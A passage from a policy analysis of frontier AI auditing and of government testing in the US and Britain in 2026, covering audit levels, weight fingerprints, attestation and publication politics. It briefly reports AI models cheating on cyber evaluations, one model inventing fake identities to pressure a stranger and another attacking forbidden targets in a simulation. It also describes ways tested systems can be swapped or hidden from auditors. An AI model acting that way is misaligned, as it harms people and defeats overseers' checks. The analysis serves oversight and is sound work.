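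Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They say early pilots have already reached AAL-1, and they thought AAL-2 would become feasible in the first half of 2026. They thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment. AAL-4 is meant to be strong enough to verify compliance with a treaty between rivals such as the United States and China.

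METR's investigation at OpenAI doesn't fit neatly into any of these levels. The investigators saw records that an AAL-1 audit would probably never include, but they had only six days and examined one incident rather than the whole company. The investigation also suggests that the cost estimates may be too low when auditors must analyse long agent transcripts. METR used about $400,000 worth of computing on OpenAI's models, which OpenAI supplied free, and that figure excludes people's time.

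### Who pays, by what standard, and who is qualified

Auditors have a reason to please the companies that pay them. A developer could also hire several auditors in confidence and publish only the best report. If its safety practices had a serious flaw, and five auditors each independently had a 20 percent chance of missing it, the developer would have a 67 percent chance of getting at least one clean report. Several people in New York's hiring-audit industry described something similar, saying that clients had paid for an audit and then not published it.

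Brundage and colleagues propose making auditors disclose their financial ties, standardising the terms of engagement so that companies can't shop around for easier ones, and imposing a waiting period on people who move between auditor and company. From AAL-3 up, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. A public record of every audit a company commissions would also help, because people could then see when a report had not been published.

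But refusing a fee doesn't make an auditor fully independent. METR took no payment from OpenAI apart from the free computing, yet it acknowledges that its work depends on good relations with companies. It says its awareness that it might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in affected its judgement calls when drafting the report and agreeing the redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. A legal right of access would largely remove that pressure, since an investigator wouldn't need another invitation.

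AI auditors also have no agreed standard to audit against. Financial auditors can check accounts against detailed rules, but an AI auditor may have to decide whether a company took "appropriate" measures, or whether a network was "hardened". Brundage and colleagues propose an oversight body for AI auditors, modelled on the one that inspects American accounting firms. It would set standards, subject to the government's final approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Such a body could set a poor standard too early, and companies might then do only what it requires. Brundage and colleagues take this danger seriously and want auditors to be free to choose their methods. That freedom makes audits harder to compare, and I don't think anyone has found a good solution to this trade-off yet.

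The shortage of qualified people is harder to fix quickly. An auditor of a frontier developer needs to understand machine learning, computer security, biology and how companies make decisions, and developers compete for many of the same people. The paper suggests that several firms could share an audit and that software could do the routine parts. In METR's experience, automation makes an investigation much faster but also adds errors that the investigators may not catch. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test or audit AI and might gain from the demand the proposal would create.

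### Showing that the tested model is the one in use

Even an excellent audit may not apply to the model customers use. A company could give auditors a more cautious version, or update the model the week after the audit.

A *cryptographic fingerprint*, or hash, solves part of this problem. A standard program reads the file containing the model's weights and produces a short string, such as 64 characters. The same file always produces the same string, and changing a single weight produces a completely different one. Nobody can work out the weights from the string, so the company can publish it without revealing them. The auditor computes the fingerprint of the model it tests, and an inspector later computes the fingerprint of the model on the company's servers. If the two match, the weights are the same.

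It is hard to confirm that the second fingerprint comes from the model customers are using. If the company computes it, it could use the old file while running a new one. The auditor can do a rougher check from outside by comparing the two models' answers. Suppose the tested model answers "blue" 60 percent of the time when asked to name a colour, and the public one does so 48 percent of the time. With 1,000 answers from each, a gap that large is very unlikely to be chance. Brundage and colleagues include this kind of *statistical signature* at AAL-2. It can reveal that a company has swapped the model, but it could miss a small change that affects only rare requests. A different system prompt could also shift the answers and cause a false alarm.

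Secure hardware offers a stronger check, called *remote attestation*. The chip's manufacturer builds in a secret signing key that the chip's owner can't read. When the server starts, the chip records fingerprints of the software and, if the system is set up to include them, the weights. The auditor sends a new random number, and the chip signs a report containing that number and the fingerprints, so the company can't reuse an old report. The auditor then checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key.

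The auditor then has to trust the manufacturer and the chip instead of the developer. A report also covers only the machine that signed it, so the company could send some customers' requests to other machines. If it diverted 5 percent of requests, and auditors posing as customers demanded a signed report for each of 100 random requests, they would have about a 0.6 percent chance of missing every diversion. This works only if the company can't tell the auditors from real customers. Brundage and colleagues place hardware attestation at AAL-4, which they considered infeasible in January 2026. They would also have auditors take sample chips apart to look for tampering.

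### Testing without sharing secrets

An institute that sends secret test questions to a developer's servers may not keep them secret for long. But if the developer sends its model's weights to the institute instead, someone could steal the weights.

The same kind of hardware can let an institute test a model without seeing its weights or revealing the test questions to the developer. Both sides first agree on a testing program and inspect it. The institute encrypts its questions and the developer encrypts the weights, so that only a secure machine running exactly that program can unlock them. The machine runs the test, releases the result and deletes everything else.

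In March 2026, the American institute CAISI began working with OpenMined, a non-profit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). If the work succeeds, CAISI could reuse secret questions for longer.

However, a test that releases only a score would hide cheating of the kind AISI found in its cyber evaluations. The two sides could agree to let the institute read a random sample of transcripts, but these might reveal something about how the developer trained the model. The two sides would also need to limit how many models the developer can submit. A developer that submitted 100 slightly different models and kept the one with the highest score might end up with a model that was merely lucky on those questions.

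### What a matching fingerprint leaves out

The weights are only one part of what a customer uses. Many changes that matter for safety leave them untouched.

| Change after the audit | Does the weights' fingerprint change? | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Yes | The model gains skills or refuses less often |
| Storing the same weights less precisely, to save money | Yes | Often little, so a mismatch can be a false alarm |
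| New standing instructions from the developer (a system prompt) | No | The model attempts tasks it used to decline |
| Looser filters | No | Users can reach more of what the model is able to do |
| Internet access or new tools | No | The model can act on other people's systems |
| More computing time per task | No | The model completes longer tasks |

Attestation can cover the standing instructions and filters if they run on the secure machine, but it can't easily cover a tool on another company's server or instructions that a business customer adds. If the signed report covers everything, correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions produces a mismatch just as disabling a filter does, so someone has to judge which changes need a new test.

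Brundage and colleagues suggest that each audit finding should state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when they change. For example, an auditor might write that a model with a particular fingerprint couldn't complete a specific attack with a particular filter on and no internet access. If the developer connected the model to the internet the next day, the finding would lapse, even though the fingerprint would still match.

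## Who controls testing and publication in Britain and the United States

In 2026 Britain's AISI published detailed reports on the models it tested, including accounts of its own mistakes. Its American counterpart, CAISI, largely stopped publishing. Neither institute could make a developer hand over a model, so the difference in publication comes mainly from who in each government decides what happens to the results.

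### CAISI's agreements with developers

By May 2026, CAISI had access agreements with five developers and had completed more than 40 evaluations. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from the Biden administration, and it announced those with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's AI company in May 2026.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the two older agreements gave the government access to major new models before and after release, but did not provide for public transparency about the testing. As a civilian body, CAISI could share findings with the public and other researchers, and sometimes did, but the public had no right to see them.

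### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that put national security officials in charge of a new system for testing models' hacking abilities. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmarking process and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects secret government networks, decides which models are covered after consulting other officials. The order doesn't mention CAISI, and the Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through CAISI's parent body, NIST.

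Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on is covered, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "trusted partners". These organisations, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, get early access so that they can strengthen their defences.

Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November. Officials could get the model as early as 1 September, 30 days before the first release. They could also get it as late as 28 September, because 30 days is a maximum, or not at all, because the order doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or permits.

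The Congressional Research Service lists several ways the review process could miss a dangerous model. The developer might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the problem. The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so it wouldn't identify a model whose main danger was in biology.

The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration had also required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers who know this may hesitate to refuse the administration's requests, even though the system is voluntary.

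### The halt to public reports

Shortly after Trump signed the order, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies put the order into effect. They also told it to take down its May announcement about Google, Microsoft and Musk's company. Both claims come from unnamed people quoted in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which republished a Wall Street Journal report. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, replied that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort" and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. Her reply, as quoted, neither confirmed nor denied the instructions.

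There is stronger evidence that the centre stopped publishing its research than for why it stopped. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, states without relying on unnamed sources that publication had stopped and that Congress began asking why in August. CAISI and AISI did publish at least one assessment after the reported instruction, their preliminary findings on Kimi K3 in July. But Kimi K3 is an open Chinese model, so this is little evidence that CAISI could still publish an awkward finding about an American one.

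A short pause would have been reasonable. If a civilian institute kept publishing detailed cyber results while the NSA was building a secret test of the same skills, its reports might have revealed what that test measured. The Journal's sources also described a dispute over responsibilities, with some officials complaining that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Either secrecy or this dispute could explain the halt in June, but by November it had lasted about five months.

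CAISI kept testing models internally, so some officials may have known as much as before. Everyone else, including state officials and outside researchers, had less information.

CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had also not released the framework for developers, which it had finalised in August. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, had sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration that month. The administration nevertheless declined to produce key documents, in a letter from Cairncross's office, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

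The security argument for withholding the framework is weaker than for withholding the benchmark. The order classifies the benchmarking process, because someone who knew the tasks could train a model on them or learn which attacks the government fears most. The order doesn't classify the framework, which should mostly contain terms such as how long officials keep a model and who may see it. Without those terms, outsiders can't tell what a developer has agreed to when it announces it is taking part.

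### Informal orders and a small budget

Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the White House's involvement had grown by November. They said that staff of the centre, now called CAISSI, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is formally part of the Commerce Department.

The centre also lacked stable leadership. In April, the White House forced out a new director, a former Anthropic researcher, within days of his appointment. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

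Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions, but said in a statement that Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force and asked his science advisers for a report on AI risks, and that he would ensure "continued U.S. leadership".

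The ABC News article gives no example of anyone changing a finding. But an informal reporting line leaves few documents for Congress or journalists to request. As long as the centre publishes nothing, outsiders also have no reports to compare with what its staff found.

The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget. One laboratory trial like Active Site's, which cost $1.9 million, would use nearly a fifth of the centre's annual funding. The executive order relies on existing funds, so it did not clearly give the government's testers more money. An institute with little money also has to rely more on developers for free computing and technical help, which makes it less independent of them even if no politician interferes.

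Developers have asked for a stronger centre, and in June OpenAI called for it to get more resources and responsibilities. OpenAI has good reason to want this, since the centre's staff know how to test its models, but it may also prefer a familiar civilian tester to security officials who could delay a release.

### Checking a secret benchmark

The NSA's director sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models have reached it. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, a Federation of American Scientists proposal published on 9 October 2026, argues that these jobs should be separate, because nobody outside the process has the expertise and access to catch a mistake.

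Suppose the secret benchmark has 50 tasks, and a model is covered if it solves at least 60 percent of them. Six of the tasks can't be solved because of a fault in the set-up. A new model solves 28 tasks, or 56 percent, so officials decide it isn't covered. It solved 64 percent of the 44 tasks that work. If the NSA built the benchmark, ran it and interpreted the result, the fault could go unnoticed for years.

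The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from research centres that work for the government under long-term contracts, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they don't depend on developers' money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would also publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, because outsiders currently can't judge whether a company deserved its early access.

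This would be a fairly cheap improvement, but the assessors would be much more independent of developers than of the government. The Defense Department pays for the centres' work and the NSA is part of the same department, so a centre that often disagreed with the NSA might worry about its next contract. The public also wouldn't learn about the disagreements unless someone published them, but the assessors could report each year how many models they had examined and how often the NSA had overruled them, without revealing any tasks.

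### AISI's access in the autumn of 2026

Britain publishes far more than the United States, but its access to models is less secure than the reports suggest. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI cannot legally compel companies to share models and relies on their goodwill.

This seemed to work until the summer. In June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By 9 September the Financial Times had reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI was still working with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges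 AI ‘risks’*.

The missing model was Claude Mythos 5.1. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that AISI lacked access to it, and Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of American organisations. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* links the lack of access to a request from Cairncross's office. On 24 September Politico reported that the office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from AISI until American officials had tested them. An unnamed senior official said the White House wanted to secure American systems first, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model".

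CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* reported that the White House and both companies did not immediately comment. Politico's sources were anonymous, but a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard republished as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. This makes the account better supported than most stories of this kind. The British government said AISI continued to work closely with the US government and both developers.

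On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, but they seem to count from Politico's report, and AISI had already gone without Mythos 5.1 for at least two weeks by then.

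Developers work fast enough that a 17-day delay in testing matters a good deal. AISI began testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 10 November, a week before OpenAI released it. If an American review had delayed the start by 17 days, AISI would have begun ten days after the release.

The episode also showed that AISI depends on more than developers' goodwill. The obstacle would have been the same even if both companies were happy to share their models.

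Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI make itself useful in ways that don't require early access, for example by helping British testing firms to grow and by researching how to verify claims about AI. That seems a sensible precaution in case AISI loses early access, but ministers would not learn from this work what unreleased models can do.

### The letter to the Prime Minister

On 29 November AISI's directors, whom the institute's website names as de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), sent the prime minister a four-page warning, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. Downing Street published it the next day (AI Security Institute, 2026).

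The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, a Reuters report, quotes the directors as writing that AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", because companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

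The prediction about control deserves attention because it is the judgement of well-informed people who have tested models that few others have seen, but no test result can establish it. The statement about safety techniques is easier to defend because it is only a claim that evidence is missing, which anyone who has the evidence could refute by producing it.

According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter. He cited it before a parliamentary committee on the day it appeared, while arguing for an international agreement on AI. The warning supported what he wanted to do. If the warning had instead been that his plans were pointless, the letter might not have been published, and the public would have had no way of knowing.

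AISI is part of the government too, and Parliament has at times found it hard to reach. In September, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that its July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. Saran (2026) reports in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* that the government abolished the science and technology department, to which AISI belonged, that July. AISI survived and kept publishing, but it has no founding statute, so it has little protection if a future minister wants it to publish less.

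### What Britain has proposed

The governing Labour Party promised in its election manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. A December 2025 opinion article in LabourList, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, complained that no such bill had appeared.

After receiving the letter, Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He also promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. One of its four principles is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. For now, he has asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. 10 Downing Street mentions a further £500 million in the Budget for testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection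 of schools, hospitals and councils, but doesn't say how much of it AISI will get.

The most likely route to a legal power is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which deals mainly with essential services such as energy and water. In October Narayan said, "We will legislate wherever necessary." Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that his announcement included no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

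A week after the speech, the government tabled an amendment, and descriptions of it differ a lot. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to help the government learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed rules and a consultation to follow. In an opinion article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) describes a very broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and punish those that don't comply. She says a developer could come under the bill as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model.

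Both descriptions could be accurate, because governments often take a wide power in a bill and decide later how to use it. If that is happening here, the detailed rules would matter more than the clause.

Lord Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, separately proposed three amendments on statutory powers for AISI, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. A UK Parliament amendment paper includes one that would add AISI to a clause on digital service providers. The bill was still before Parliament at the end of November. Even if the government's clause becomes law as Smith describes it, ministers could assign testing to a cyber regulator instead of AISI.

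### Secrecy, goodwill and compulsion

At the end of November 2026 the two systems compared like this:

| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | CAISSI, and the NSA for the classified cyber benchmark | AISI |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary, with possible powers in a bill |
| What the public gets | Almost no new results since June | Detailed reports, without the most sensitive material |
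| Formal place in government | CAISSI in the Commerce Department, the NSA in the Defense Department | A research body within government, with no founding statute |
| Yearly budget | $10 million for CAISSI | About eight times as much |

Some secrecy is necessary, but an institute can keep its tasks secret and still publish how many runs it made, what help the model had and what went wrong. Because AISI disclosed the router error in its Zero Energy range, readers could treat the models' perfect success rate with more caution. If the NSA's benchmark has a similar error, only people cleared to see the benchmark can allow for it.

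The Associated Press compares AI testing with government crash tests, whose results anyone can look up. The comparison has limits because AI test results, unlike crash test results, could help attackers. But officials could still publish whether a model was covered, when they tested it and for how long, which would help attackers very little.

Voluntary access has advantages over a legal demand. Developers have given AISI both models with their safeguards removed and unreleased versions of their filters, and a lawmaker might not have known to ask for either. But testers who depend on a developer for future access have a reason to avoid offending it, as METR admitted about its own work at OpenAI.

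AISI does not seem to have been very tactful with developers. It reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented fake identities to pressure a stranger, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked forbidden targets in a simulation. These findings are only partly reassuring, because outsiders can't read any criticisms that testers left out. Nothing suggests that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 in retaliation, and the White House's request explains the decision well enough. But because the arrangement is voluntary, an offended developer could stop sharing models and give another reason.

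A legal requirement to allow testing would deal with a developer that refuses. Congress has considered bills that would require testing before release, and the EU can already demand access. A British law would be less effective if the US government ordered the refusal. An American company that got contradictory instructions from the two governments would probably obey its own, and could decide not to sell the model in Britain. Business Standard reports that the US government had already blocked Anthropic earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

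Smith worries about this dependence. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 percent in the EU. Britain had no power to demand models for testing at the time, so the 7 percent can't show how much delay such a power would add. The higher EU figure is consistent with stricter AI rules causing delays, but the EU also has stricter rules in other areas, such as competition between large platforms.

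A legal power also can't make a company candid. The European Commission received incident reports from OpenAI and Anthropic and still lacked an overall picture. Missing information could be harder to spot when an institute tests a model. Suppose a developer's engineers know that certain tools double a model's success rate on hacking tasks. If the law requires only access, the company can deliver the model on time without mentioning the tools. The institute would then publish, in good faith, a success rate that was far too low.

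Britain could keep relying on cooperation for ordinary testing, with a legal power to use if a developer refuses. Publication needs a separate rule. If the law required a short public summary by a fixed date after each model's release, neither the developer nor a minister could decide whether to publish after seeing the result. Developers might share a little less in response, and ministers could no longer choose which warnings the public hears.
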